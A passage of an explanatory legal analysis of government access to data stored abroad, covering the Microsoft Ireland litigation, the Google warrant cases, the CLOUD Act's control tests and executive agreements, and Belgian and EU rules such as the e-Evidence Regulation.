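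Carney argued against the dissenters that people are troubled by a foreign government reaching into an American data center because location still matters to them. She then applied the disclosure theory to a hypothetical Irish provider with an American branch. The provider held an Irish citizen's messages in Ireland and would break Irish law by producing them. As she understood the dissenters' reasoning, an order to the branch would still be purely domestic. Cabranes accepted this if a judge had found probable cause of a crime in the United States and the company disclosed the data there. Raggi and Christopher Droney, the fourth dissenter, each wanted to leave foreign providers for another case, although all four dissenters had joined one another's opinions.

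Both approaches had a weakness. Carney's made the outcome depend on a company's storage policy, and the dissenters' would treat hardly any order as extraterritorial, because the government always wants the data delivered in the United States. The problem with Carney's approach soon became more serious, because other providers did not store mailboxes as Microsoft did.

### Google's moving data

Google broke some files into pieces it called shards and stored the shards in different countries. Its network moved data between data centers automatically, as often as efficiency required, so a file's location could change between the day a prosecutor applied for a warrant and the day Google received it. Until the *Microsoft* ruling in July 2016, Google answered warrants by searching its whole network. Afterward, it handed over only data it could confirm was in the United States.

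One practical reason for the change appears in a court filing published by Docket Alarm, an online court records service. Google's tools for answering legal demands collected data from all its servers and saved it in the United States, and Google believed that using them would go beyond what the Second Circuit allowed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in *In Re Google Magistrate Opinion* (2017) that Google produced no Gmail data for two accounts because it stored all of that data abroad. According to the government's petition for rehearing, Yahoo told investigators that it would not even preserve data outside the United States, so the data might disappear before anyone could ask for it.

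On February 3, 2017, Magistrate Judge Thomas Rueter in Philadelphia issued the first major ruling on Google's new policy, *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google*. The case concerned two investigations, one into a fraud and the other into a theft of trade secrets. The suspects lived in the United States, the suspected crimes took place there, and the people they exchanged messages with were there too. Any other country's only obvious interest was that some of the data might be stored on its territory.

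Mutual legal assistance could not help here. A prosecutor who wants Ireland's help has to tell the Irish authorities that the evidence is in Ireland, and Google could not always determine which country the data was in. Only Google's legal team could access users' messages to answer official demands, and everyone on that team worked in the United States. At the hearing, Google's lawyer could only suggest that the government try to get the Act changed.

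Rueter ordered Google to produce everything. He assumed that the Act's focus was privacy, as Carney had found, but disagreed with Carney about where Google would invade it. A seizure requires meaningful interference with someone's possession of a thing, and copying data leaves the user with full access to it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1987 that a police officer did not seize a stereo by writing down its serial numbers. Google also regularly moved its users' data without telling them. Rueter therefore found no seizure abroad.

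A drawback of that reasoning is that a foreign police force would seize nothing in California if it made a provider copy an American's mailbox from a server there.

In August, District Judge Juan Sánchez upheld the order in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (2017), relying more on the words of the Act. The section that authorizes these warrants is titled "Required disclosure of customer communications or records", and each of its main provisions sets out when the government may require a provider to disclose something. He took disclosure to be the focus, but thought the result would be the same if it were privacy, because a user loses privacy under the Act only when the provider gives the data to the government. He also doubted that Google did anything abroad, because its employees in California sent queries to foreign data centers, and the servers responded without help from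 staff there.

According to Sánchez, every magistrate and district judge who had considered the Second Circuit's reasoning by then had rejected it. Sánchez listed decisions from seven federal districts, including New Jersey, the District of Columbia, and two in California. All seven were outside the Second Circuit, so its ruling did not bind those judges. In September 2017 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that Google would comply with new warrants outside the Second Circuit but might still appeal in existing cases.

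The agreement among these judges is strong evidence that a rule based only on where data is stored could not work for a network like Google's. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft's case, where the whole mailbox was in one known place and its owner might have been Irish. In the Philadelphia case, the suspects were American residents and no foreign government could identify data that was under its protection. A judge could accept the Google rulings and still think Ireland had a claim to be consulted about the mailbox in Dublin.

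### Ireland's position and the dispute between Daskal and Woods

Ireland filed a brief with the Second Circuit in December 2014 supporting neither side. It pointed to its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States and offered to consider a request under the treaty "as expeditiously as possible". Carney read the brief to mean that Ireland had certainly not given up its claim to control data stored on its territory.

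Ireland's offer weakened the argument that prosecutors had no other way to get these messages. Even a slow treaty request would probably have finished before the lawsuit, which lasted more than four years. But the offer covered only one mailbox, and the government wanted a general rule. Google alone received 3,716 warrants, covering 9,412 accounts, in the second half of 2015, and many of the countries that might hold such data had no treaty with the United States.

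Legal scholars meanwhile debated whether data needed new rules of jurisdiction. Jennifer Daskal, an American law professor, argued in *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015) that territorial rules suit data poorly. Those rules assume that people can tell what is inside a territory from what is outside it, and that the difference matters. Data crosses borders quickly and by routes that look arbitrary, and its owner, the person reading it and the disk that holds it may be in three different countries. She saw no good reason why a suspect's privacy or an investigator's access should depend on where a file was at a given moment. But she also asked why one state should be free to take data from another just because technology made it possible.

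Andrew Keane Woods, another American law professor, replied in *Against Data Exceptionalism* (2016) that none of this was new. Money and debts also cross borders instantly, can be divided, and have no obvious location. Courts had dealt with them for generations by asking which states had a real connection to the dispute and using comity when several did. In his view, data sits on physical machines that companies own and states can regulate, so judges should apply the ordinary principles. Several states may have valid claims, and the difficulty is managing the overlap.

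The bank cases partly support Woods, since judges had weighed German and Cayman interests without any special theory of bank records. But Boehringer had chosen to bank in Frankfurt and knew whose secrecy rules protected it, whereas a Gmail user does not choose where Google stores the shards of their data and cannot find out. Comity also requires a judge to know which country's interests to weigh, and in the Google cases the location of the data did not identify one.

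Woods's position can be defended against this objection if the judge considers other connections, such as where the user lives and where the crime took place. Daskal's argument is harder to reconcile with the Microsoft record. Carney stressed that even data that anyone can recall instantly "has been stored somewhere", and in this case it was stored in a single data center in Ireland. Territory is still a workable basis for jurisdiction over data that stays where its owner expects, such as the data of business customers who pay for a chosen region.

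The two scholars agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both rejected the Second Circuit's rule that the location of a server could decide a case by itself. Carney also had reservations about the rule. In 2017 she wrote that a more flexible test might have let her consider the customer's residence and citizenship, the provider's nationality and its storage practices, but that the Supreme Court's focus test did not allow this.

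### The Supreme Court argument and the order of April 2018

In October 2017, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal. SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* reproduces the question before the Court, which was whether a provider must comply with such a warrant by "making disclosure in the United States", even if it had decided to store the material abroad. That wording favored the government because it placed the relevant act in the United States and treated the foreign location as the company's choice.

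The docket on Justia lists briefs in support of neither party from Ireland, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Groups of technology companies, European business associations and members of the European Parliament also filed briefs.

On February 27, 2018, Michael Dreeben argued for the government and Joshua Rosenkranz for Microsoft. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether Microsoft's theory would let the company store every American's email in Canada or Mexico and advertise that the government could not get it without a treaty request. Justice Ginsburg asked whether the Court would do better to leave the law as it was and let Congress act. The justices saw difficulties on both sides, but their questions are poor evidence of how the Court would have voted.

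On March 23, 2018, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data in their possession, custody, or control whether it is inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant for the same information under the amended law. Both sides asked the Court to end the case, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The Supreme Court Dismisses As Moot Microsoft Case*. The Media Institute (2018) reported that Microsoft agreed on the condition that the justices also vacate earlier rulings in the dispute.

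On April 17, 2018, the Court declared the case moot in a three-page unsigned opinion, *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). Both sides accepted that the new warrant had replaced the old one, so they no longer had a live dispute for a court to resolve. The justices vacated, or cancelled, the Second Circuit's judgment. They told that court to vacate the contempt finding and the 2014 refusal to quash the warrant, and then to have the district court dismiss the case.

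In its order, the Court did not decide whether the 1986 Act had reached the messages in Dublin, whether the Act's focus was privacy or disclosure, or whether Microsoft would have seized anything in Ireland. It also made no finding on Ireland's rights under international law. It quoted the CLOUD Act's new provision and noted the new warrant, but did not rule on the validity of either because nobody had challenged them. The Second Circuit's opinion was no longer binding, though lawyers could still cite its reasoning as persuasive authority. The order did not affect the Google rulings, which were separate cases.

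## The CLOUD Act of 2018 and how it works

Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, as part of a large spending law that President Trump signed on March 23, 2018. One part of the act makes the location of data irrelevant when a communications company answers a US order, which ended the Microsoft Ireland case. The other part lets selected foreign governments send their own orders directly to American companies.

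The CLOUD Act quickly changed what the FBI could obtain, as Hemmings and colleagues recount. In February 2018, the FBI could not obtain data from Trump lawyer Michael Cohen's Gmail account that Google had stored outside the United States. In April, once the Act was in force, a judge approved a new warrant.

### The operative sentence

The rule on location is section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. It applies to providers of an "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive messages, or a "remote computing service", which offers computer storage or processing to the public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists email providers, cell phone companies, social media platforms and cloud storage services as examples. A company that rents out computing power to the public can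 also qualify, because the definition of a remote computing service includes processing. An online shop does not qualify merely because it uses the internet.

The Act covers the contents of communications and "any record or other information pertaining to a customer or subscriber", including the text of emails, login times and payment details. It does not cover most of a provider's own business papers, such as its contracts with suppliers, but prosecutors can still demand those with an ordinary subpoena under the older bank cases.

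The provider must comply with "the obligations of this chapter to preserve, backup, or disclose" this material. "This chapter" is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, so the sentence creates no new kind of order, and investigators still need a warrant, court order or subpoena under the 1986 Act.

The duty covers whatever is in the provider's possession, custody, or control, whether "located within or outside of the United States". This wording clearly indicates that the law applies abroad, an indication the Second Circuit had not found in the 1986 Act.

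A provider that hands over only part of what a warrant covers risks being held in contempt. In June 2026 the Justice Department settled civil contempt proceedings against an American technology company that had not fully complied with a search warrant, according to *Partial Compliance Is Not Compliance* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### What investigators still need

To read someone's messages, investigators still need a warrant that describes the data they want, and a judge must find probable cause. The 1986 Act lets them obtain some older email with a subpoena, but in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant. Hemmings and colleagues note that the Justice Department then changed its practice to seek warrants for stored messages.

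A US court still needs personal jurisdiction over the provider. The US Department of Justice says the Act brought no new companies under American jurisdiction. But foreign companies could already fall under it, so a European provider with enough business in the United States has the same duties under the Act as Microsoft.

### Legal right and practical ability

The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control". The same words appear in the federal rules on evidence in civil and criminal cases, and judges will probably borrow from decisions under those rules. Companies seldom dispute possession or custody, because they either have the material or do not. They argue over control, and American courts have used two tests for it.

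Under the legal-right test, a company controls data that it is entitled to obtain, for example because it owns the business that holds them. Under the practical-ability test, it controls data that it is able to obtain. Suppose a German hospital hires an American company to maintain its records system. The contract forbids the company's engineers to copy patient files, but their administrator accounts would let them do it. The company has a good argument that it lacks control under the legal-right test, but a weak one under the practical-ability test.

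A company can also have a legal right to data that it cannot access itself. For example, an American company may own a French firm whose staff hold all the passwords. The parent cannot log in, but it can instruct the firm's directors to hand over a file. That would be enough for a judge who applies the legal-right test, but a judge who applies the practical-ability test would also ask whether the directors follow such instructions.

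Hemmings and colleagues suggest that judges in effect consider legal control and day-to-day control together. In their reading of the cases, very strong control of either kind is enough alone, and moderate amounts of both may also be enough. Routine handling of the data is strong evidence of control. In the 1959 Citibank case, the court reasoned that an officer who could have a branch's records sent to head office for the bank's own purposes could also have them sent for the government. A contractual right to enter a database is weak evidence of control if the company has never used that right. Most of these decisions come from lawsuits over companies' own documents, so applying the scheme to warrants for customers' messages is a prediction.

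The Justice Department relies on the official commentary to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties. Under that commentary, a person has control of data stored elsewhere if they can "freely control production of the data" from inside the country that issues the order. This standard is close to the practical-ability test, and an engineer in Seattle with access to a server in Dublin would meet it.

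Having control in the American sense is different from being a "controller" under EU data protection law, where the controller is the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a "processor". A cloud company is often only a processor, but it can still have control in the American sense. In 2019 a federal judge in Alaska held that a contractor running a database for the state had possession and custody of it and could be made to produce it, although the state objected.

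Courts have also demanded more from parties to a case than from outsiders, since a party has a reason to hide evidence. An email provider is usually an outsider, so Hemmings and colleagues expect judges to read "control" somewhat more narrowly for providers than for companies under investigation.

### Four companies

**A US parent with an EU subsidiary.** If an Ohio company owns all of a Dutch cloud firm, an American court would almost certainly find that the parent controls the firm's data, because the parent can tell the firm what to do with it. Majority ownership would probably also be enough. For smaller stakes, Hemmings and colleagues suggest a comparison with American banking law, which treats 25% of the voting shares as control and presumes that a holder of less than 5% has none. They concede that 25% may not be enough if a majority owner objects. The U.S. Department of Justice says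 only that control over a subsidiary's data depends on the facts. The Dutch firm could lock the parent's staff out of its systems, as some sovereign clouds do. That would weaken the argument that the parent has the practical ability to get the data, but the parent would keep its rights as owner.

A US subsidiary does not control its EU parent's files merely because the parent owns it. In 2006 a federal court in Connecticut found that an American company did not control its foreign parent's information, partly because it neither needed the information for its business nor routinely received it. But in 2007 a court in Missouri ordered a US subsidiary to produce its German parent's documents. The two companies had interlocking management, and the subsidiary had previously obtained documents from the parent by asking for them.

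A German cloud company whose New York office only sells subscriptions has a good defense against a US order for mailboxes in Frankfurt. The defense gets much weaker if engineers in New York take over technical support at night with full access to those mailboxes. Prosecutors can also try to avoid the question of whether the New York office controls the mailboxes by serving the order on the German parent. They would then have to show that the parent's own dealings with the United States give the court jurisdiction, as they did in the Marc Rich case.

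When a foreign company's only US link is its customers, control is easy to show because the company holds the data itself, and the dispute is over personal jurisdiction. A Finnish hosting firm that advertises to American businesses is more exposed to US jurisdiction than one that a few Americans happened to find online. Even a court with jurisdiction may struggle to enforce its order. It can fine the firm for contempt, but it cannot collect the fine unless the firm has money or property within the court's reach. A company without American assets is therefore much harder to compel than the Bank of Nova Scotia was.

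A provider that holds encrypted data but no key must still hand over the data, along with any account records it can read. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity, described one such service, Apple's Advanced Data Protection, in testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Foreign Influence on American's Data Through the CLOUD Act* (2025). Only the user has the key, so nobody else can decrypt the files stored on Apple's servers. A warrant to Apple would produce files that investigators cannot read, and section 2713 gives them no power to make Apple break the encryption. They would have to get the key from the user or the user's device, or find another law that helps. If a provider stores the customer's keys and can use them, encryption still protects the data from thieves but gives much less protection against a court order.

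### The motion to quash

The CLOUD Act gives providers a special way to object when an American order conflicts with foreign law. Only the provider can file this motion, so a customer who learns of the order cannot. It must do so within 14 days of receiving the order, unless the government agrees to more time or the court allows it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the provider must reasonably believe three things or be able to show them:

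1. The target is not a "US person", which includes citizens and permanent residents, and does not live in the United States.
2. Disclosure would create a material risk of breaking a foreign country's law.
3. That country has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act.

A judge may then cancel or change the order if the judge finds that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the target is a foreigner living abroad, and that the interests of justice favor doing so. To decide what justice requires, the judge weighs factors listed in the Act, including both governments' interests, the penalties the provider might face, the customer's nationality and ties to the United States, the importance of the data, and whether investigators could get them in time by another route. Congress thus partly addressed Judge Lynch's 2016 complaint that the law ignored who the customer was,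 but only for providers that can use the motion.

Very few providers can use the motion because of the third condition. By 2026 the United States had agreements only with the United Kingdom and Australia. Microsoft could not have used the motion for the mailbox in Dublin, because Ireland has no agreement. The restriction gives other governments a reason to negotiate an agreement.

The motion is available where conflicts are least common, because each country that signs an agreement promises to remove legal barriers to the other's orders. Some conflicts remain. Under the British agreement, for example, the United States may not target people in Britain. American prosecutors who want a Londoner's mailbox from an American company can use an ordinary US warrant outside the agreement, but British law may still forbid the disclosure. The motion could help in such a case.

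For every other country, the Act preserves ordinary comity, which Citibank and the Bank of Nova Scotia had invoked without success. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts and commentators often call this doctrine vague. The U.S. Department of Justice says that the government could narrow its request, negotiate, or use a treaty instead, but does not promise to do any of these. A provider with a German customer therefore has to rely on the prosecutor or the judge to show restraint.

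### Agreements with other governments

Executive agreements deal with a different obstacle. American law generally forbids US providers to give the contents of messages to a foreign government, even when a foreign judge has ordered it for a purely local crime. Richard Salgado, who ran Google's responses to law enforcement for more than 13 years, told Congress that breaking this ban can be a felony (Salgado 2025, *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*). The ban does not cover other records, such as a customer's name, but a foreign prosecutor who wants the messages normally has to use mutual legal assistance.

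An agreement lifts the ban for qualifying orders. If two people in Britain plan a crime by email through an American provider, British investigators can obtain an order under British law and send it directly to the company. They don't need to go to an American judge or show probable cause. American law does not oblige the company to comply, so Britain has to enforce the order under its own law. The US authorities do not review each order in advance, but they can declare that the agreement does not apply to a particular order.

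For each of these agreements, the Act requires the US attorney general to certify to Congress that the other country protects privacy and civil liberties. Each order must concern serious crime, rest on credible facts, identify a specific person or account, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. An order may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. An agreement expires after five years unless the United States renews it.

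The British and American governments signed the first agreement on October 3, 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019), and it entered into force three years later. The department's *CLOUD Act Resources* dates the Australian agreement to December 15, 2021. In June 2025, Salgado thought the Australian agreement was still not fully operational.

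Talks with the European Union began in 2019 and, after a pause, resumed in March 2023. Daskal's *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (2026) reports that these talks and those with Canada had stalled by March 2026. DFRLab's policy paper *Sovereignty without borders* (August 2026) attributed a freeze in the EU talks to political events earlier that year. Daskal wants Congress to state explicitly that the United States may sign agreements with bodies such as the EU, because the Act was written with individual countries in mind.

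Some opponents in Canada don't want any agreement. BSIA (2026), a Canadian special report, argues that one would let American authorities obtain Canadian data under standards that would be unconstitutional in Canada. Its main example is records about communications, which American investigators can often get without a warrant. The objection is stronger for data held by Canadian companies than for data held by American companies, which US orders can already reach. For Canadian companies, an agreement would remove Canadian legal barriers to handing data over. Canada could also insist on the protection that Britain obtained, which bars the United States from using the agreement to target people in Britain.

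### Who has used the agreements

Britain has used the U.S.-U.K. agreement far more than the United States has. Salgado (2025), in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*, analyzes the Justice Department's first report to Congress on the agreement, which covers about two years from October 2022. Britain sent American providers 20,142 requests in that time, while the United States sent British providers 63.

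Only 37 of the British requests were orders for stored data. The other 20,105 came under the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance law, and most were wiretaps, which capture messages as people send them. Treaty requests cannot be used for wiretaps, so the agreement gave Britain a new power. One purpose of the agreement was to shorten the queue of treaty requests at the Justice Department, but it did little to achieve this because Britain kept sending them at the same rate as before.

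BSIA sees these numbers as evidence of large-scale surveillance. The British government says the agreement contributed to 368 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tons of illegal drugs in the first half of 2024. Both may be right, but outsiders cannot compare the benefit with the intrusion because the report to Congress does not state how many of the wiretaps produced anything useful or how many Americans' messages they picked up by accident.

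The United States made only 63 requests, 62 of them for stored information. The number was low partly because most British providers are phone companies that serve people in Britain, whom the United States may not target under the agreement. Some providers also hesitated to comply because they feared liability under British data protection law.

The Justice Department renewed the British agreement in late 2024 after certifying that Britain had "robust" privacy protections. A few months later, news reports revealed that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to weaken the encryption of its cloud backups. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the attorney general to re-examine the certification, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The CLOUD Act requires agreements to be neutral on encryption, so they can't create a duty to decrypt or stop a government from demanding decryption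 under its own law. But as Representative Jamie Raskin pointed out at the House Judiciary Committee hearing, the order was useful to Britain only because the agreement would let it collect the decrypted data from Apple.

### How often US warrants reach data abroad

The 63 American requests do not include ordinary warrants served on American companies for data they store abroad, which need no agreement. Companies' own reports are a better guide to those. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* gives these figures for July to December 2025:

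| What Microsoft counted | Number |
|---|---|
| US law enforcement demands for consumer data | 5,587 |
| Warrants among them for content stored outside the United States | 115 |
| Law enforcement requests worldwide for enterprise customers' data | 190 |
| Enterprise requests that forced Microsoft to disclose content | 45, of which 31 were from US law enforcement |
| Non-US enterprise customers whose content, stored outside the United States, went to US law enforcement | 3, of which one was in the EU or the neighboring EFTA countries |

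Criminal investigators rarely obtained foreign organizations' content from Microsoft. One reason is that the Justice Department advises prosecutors to ask the organization for its data when that is practical and would not harm the investigation. Microsoft also tries to redirect requests for a customer's data to the customer. Because the department's advice is policy, a later administration could change it without Congress's approval. Daskal proposes writing it into law.

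The 115 warrants sought content stored abroad, but the report does not state how many succeeded or how many of the users were foreigners. A warrant for an American's mailbox stored in Dublin would also count. Microsoft defines an enterprise customer as an organization that buys more than 50 user licenses for one of its commercial cloud products or subscribes to Azure, its cloud computing platform, so a small law firm or town council may fall outside that definition. The figure of three customers also does not show how much data was involved, which could range from three mailboxes to thousands of files.

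The biggest gap in Microsoft's figures is orders from US intelligence agencies. American law lets the company publish the number of these orders only in broad ranges and after a delay. For the first half of 2025, it reported between 0 and 499 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person can have several accounts. The report does not show where the data were or whether any accounts belonged to foreign companies or governments. A European ministry can conclude from Microsoft's figures that American police rarely obtain data like its own from the company, but it can't conclude the same about American intelligence agencies. The figures also don't cover other cloud companies.

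### Whether the Act widened US power

The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that the Act only restored the law as everyone had understood it before 2016. Providers had routinely produced data from abroad until the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft, and most other courts that considered the question disagreed with that ruling. The Budapest Convention had long required its members to be able to order companies on their territory to produce data the companies control, with no exception for data stored elsewhere. The department adds that the ruling hurt foreign governments because, while it stood, American authorities could not always collect data stored abroad when another country requested it under a treaty.

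This account makes the old law sound more settled than it was. In the Microsoft case, the government had conceded that the warrant provisions did not apply abroad. Companies had routinely complied with warrants for data stored abroad, but no court had tested whether they had to until Microsoft refused.

Others read the Act as an extension of American power. The law review article *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* concludes that it gave these warrants "an extraterritorial reach". The change was clear in the Second Circuit, where warrants could not reach data stored in Dublin until the Act was signed on March 23, 2018. Representative Andy Biggs, who chaired the 2025 hearing, described the Act as filling a gap, since it had been unclear whether investigators could get such data.

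Defenders of the Act reply that it did not lower the standard for a warrant, create a new kind of order or bring new companies under US jurisdiction. That is correct, but it does not address the location of the data, which was the whole dispute in *Microsoft*. Hemmings and colleagues argue that the Act confirmed an existing power if the government would have won in the Supreme Court, and created a new one if Microsoft would have won. Peter Swire, one of the three co-authors, had predicted that the government would win.

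Practice before 2016 supports the Justice Department's view that the Act did not expand American authority, while the law in New York immediately before the Act supports critics who say it did. Neither comparison affects what a provider must do now. The part of the Act that helps foreign governments is a less disputed expansion, because no treaty had ever let British police order an American company to wiretap its users.

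## Other countries' orders for data held abroad, 2007 to 2026

Nine years before the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, Belgium fined Yahoo for refusing to hand over data held in California. Since then, the European Union, Britain, Brazil and Canada have made or enforced rules for data held abroad. Each rule requires a hook, meaning a connection that lets the state give the company orders. A control hook exists when the company is within the state's territory and can obtain the data. A service hook exists when the company offers its service to people in the territory, even if it has no office there.

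A hosting firm with offices only in Finland is unlikely to be covered by a control rule in Brazil, but a service rule may cover it as soon as it seeks Brazilian customers. Service rules therefore cover many more companies, but they are harder to enforce against a company with no staff or money in the country.

### Article 18 of the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, bases jurisdiction on both presence in a country and offering services there. Article 18, reproduced by Eurojust (2024), the EU agency through which national prosecutors cooperate, requires each member country to empower its authorities to order "a person in its territory" to submit computer data in that person's possession or control. They must also be able to order a provider "offering its services in the territory" to submit subscriber information about those services.

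The Council of Europe points out that the first half covers any stored data, but only when the person who controls it is in the territory. The second half can cover a company with no office in the country, but only for subscriber information, such as the account holder's name, address and payment details. It does not cover messages or records of who contacted whom.

In 2017 the committee that oversees the treaty adopted guidance on subscriber information. According to the Council of Europe, the guidance covers providers outside the state and data on servers "somewhere in the cloud". The guidance is not binding, but no member country may opt out of Article 18. The treaty requires countries to create these powers in their own law, but it does not let one country's police enforce an order on another's territory.

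### Belgium's cases against Yahoo and Skype

In 2007 a prosecutor in the Belgian town of Termonde, investigating an online fraud that involved a Yahoo email address, asked the company in California for data to identify the user. Yahoo replied that the request had to go through international channels, according to The Brussels Times' *Confirmation of Yahoo fine for refusing to collaborate with Belgian police*. In 2009 a local court fined Yahoo 55,000 euros, plus 10,000 euros for each further day of refusal.

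Appeal courts acquitted Yahoo twice. Vandendriessche (2012), who translated the second acquittal, summarized it as finding that a "virtual presence" in Belgium was not enough to create a duty to cooperate. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court for criminal cases, annulled both acquittals. The legal news service Lexgo reported that a third appeal court, in Antwerp, then convicted Yahoo in 2013 and fined it 44,000 euros, half of it conditional.

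The Court of Cassation upheld that conviction on December 1, 2015. Its judgment, in Johan Vandendriessche's *Case Translation* (2016), accepts that a state may normally use coercion only on its own territory, but concludes that Belgium had stayed within this limit:

1. A state acts on its own territory when the measure has a sufficient link with that territory. How strong the link must be depends on the nature and scope of the measure.
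2. This measure concerned only identification data, and only providers active in Belgium.
3. It did not require Belgian officials to go abroad, or any physical act there.
4. A provider that refuses commits the offense where the authorities should have received the information, which is in Belgium.
5. A Belgian judge who convicts the provider therefore does not exercise extraterritorial jurisdiction.

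To show that Yahoo was active in Belgium, the Antwerp judges cited its yahoo.be address, its use of the local language, its advertisements based on users' location, and its complaint box and helpdesk for Belgian users.

The fourth step would justify too much, because any state could make a foreign company's refusal a domestic offense by demanding delivery at home. The third is true only in a narrow sense, since somebody or something at Yahoo still had to retrieve the record. The American government made a similar argument about the mailbox in Dublin. The first step is more persuasive, because it allows a weaker link to justify a less intrusive demand. The Antwerp judges accepted that Yahoo's objection might succeed for data in the United States with no Belgian connection, if the holder could not be reached in Belgium. They suggested that the contents of emails might be such a case.

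After the first fine, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the court's logic would subject any service generally available online to the laws of every country. Techdirt's *Belgium Fines Yahoo For Protecting User Privacy On Its US Servers* quotes the warning with approval. The final judgment is narrower, because it covers only companies that actively direct their business at Belgian consumers. According to Lexgo, a provider unwilling to cooperate could also exclude Belgian internet addresses, though it would then lose the Belgian market.

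The Skype case went further. In an organized crime investigation, a Belgian judge ordered Skype, whose seat and servers were in Luxembourg, to provide data about a suspect's calls and to help with a wiretap. Skype answered that it was not a telecoms operator and had no technical means to comply. A court fined it 30,000 euros in 2016. According to a second Lexgo report, the court held that Skype had chosen to enter the Belgian market and should have designed its service to allow such help. An appeal court upheld the fine in 2017. Lincoln Daily News' *Skype loses Belgian court appeal* reports that, because the data originated in Belgium, the judges also rejected the argument that Luxembourg could block cooperation.

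Belgium's Court of Cassation rejected Skype's last appeal on February 19, 2019. The public prosecutor's office at the court had recommended quashing the conviction because Skype supplied software and did not hold the contents of its users' conversations. According to the court's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2019*, the ruling requires a provider that actively directs its business at Belgian consumers to cooperate over communications in Belgium, wherever its seat or infrastructure is. The court also held that the investigating judge did not have to ask Luxembourg for help and was not bound by Luxembourg law.

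This is hard to reconcile with the limits in the Yahoo case, where the court stressed that Belgium wanted only identification data and required no physical act abroad. A wiretap captures the contents of conversations, and Skype would have had to change its systems to allow one. The order to Skype was therefore partly a conduct order, and much of the conduct would probably have taken place in Luxembourg.

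### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The European Union adopted a common service rule in July 2023, in Regulation 2023/1543 and a companion directive. The Regulation has applied in every member state except Denmark since August 18, 2026. It covers providers that offer services in the EU, including American ones, and according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), where they store the data is not decisive. Unlike the service half of Article 18, it also covers the contents of messages.

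Suppose an investigating judge in Lyon wants the mailbox of a fraud suspect who lives in Spain. The email company is American and has its European office in Dublin. The judge would proceed as follows:

1. **Find the representative.** The directive requires each provider to designate an establishment or legal representative in at least one member state to receive orders. The provider must also give it the authority and resources to comply, as the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) explains. Here that is the Dublin office.
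2. **Issue the order.** The judge sends Dublin a European Production Order. For the contents of messages, a judge has to issue or approve it, and the offense must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. For subscriber data, a prosecutor can issue one for any offense. A separate European Preservation Order can stop the provider from deleting data for 60 days, and for 30 more if the authorities extend it.
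3. **Notify Ireland.** Because the judge wants contents and the suspect lives outside France, the Irish authorities must receive a copy. They have ten days to refuse on limited grounds, which include legal privilege, press freedom and a manifest breach of fundamental rights. No notice is necessary if the suspect lives in France and committed the crime there.
4. **Wait for the data.** McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* gives the deadlines as 10 days in ordinary cases and 8 hours in emergencies, such as an imminent threat to someone's life. In an emergency the provider does not wait for Ireland, which can still object afterward.
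5. **Deal with any conflict of laws.** If disclosure would break the law of a country outside the EU, the provider has ten days to object. A judge who still wants the data must then ask a French court to review the order, and the provider can hold the data back until it decides.
6. **Enforce the order.** If the provider refuses without a good reason, France can ask Ireland to enforce the order. The provider risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

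Member states have agreed in advance to accept each other's orders, and the Irish authorities still carry out any enforcement in Ireland. The Regulation is therefore more consistent with the territorial limit on enforcement than the Belgian rulings are, at least inside the EU. A country outside the EU that hosts the data has given no such consent.

In the example, Ireland receives notice because the company has an office in Dublin, while Spain, where the suspect lives, receives none. The Irish authorities may know nothing about the suspect and have little reason to spend time on the case. They are likely to receive far more notices than most, because many technology companies have their European offices in Ireland. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) describes the country as a hub that stores and processes vast amounts of potentially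 relevant data. ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out* notes that nobody in the second state reviews an order for subscriber data before it arrives.

The review for conflicting laws is likely to matter most to American companies, because the EU has no executive agreement that would lift the US ban on giving message contents to foreign governments. The French court would weigh the interests behind the American law, how closely the case and the company are connected to each country, the seriousness of the crime, and the penalties the company might face. A company cannot object solely because the data is stored outside the EU.

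This protection is broader than the special motion under the CLOUD Act. A provider can use it whatever the suspect's nationality, and for a conflict with the law of any country outside the EU, not just those that have signed an agreement. However, a court in the state seeking the evidence makes the decision.

On March 27, 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully putting the directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). When the Regulation began to apply in August, significant gaps remained in the Netherlands and many other states, the Dutch law firm Houthoff wrote in *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026). The Regulation leaves each state to set the penalties and name the authorities that will enforce orders, so the threat of a 2% fine may have little force in a state that has not yet done so.

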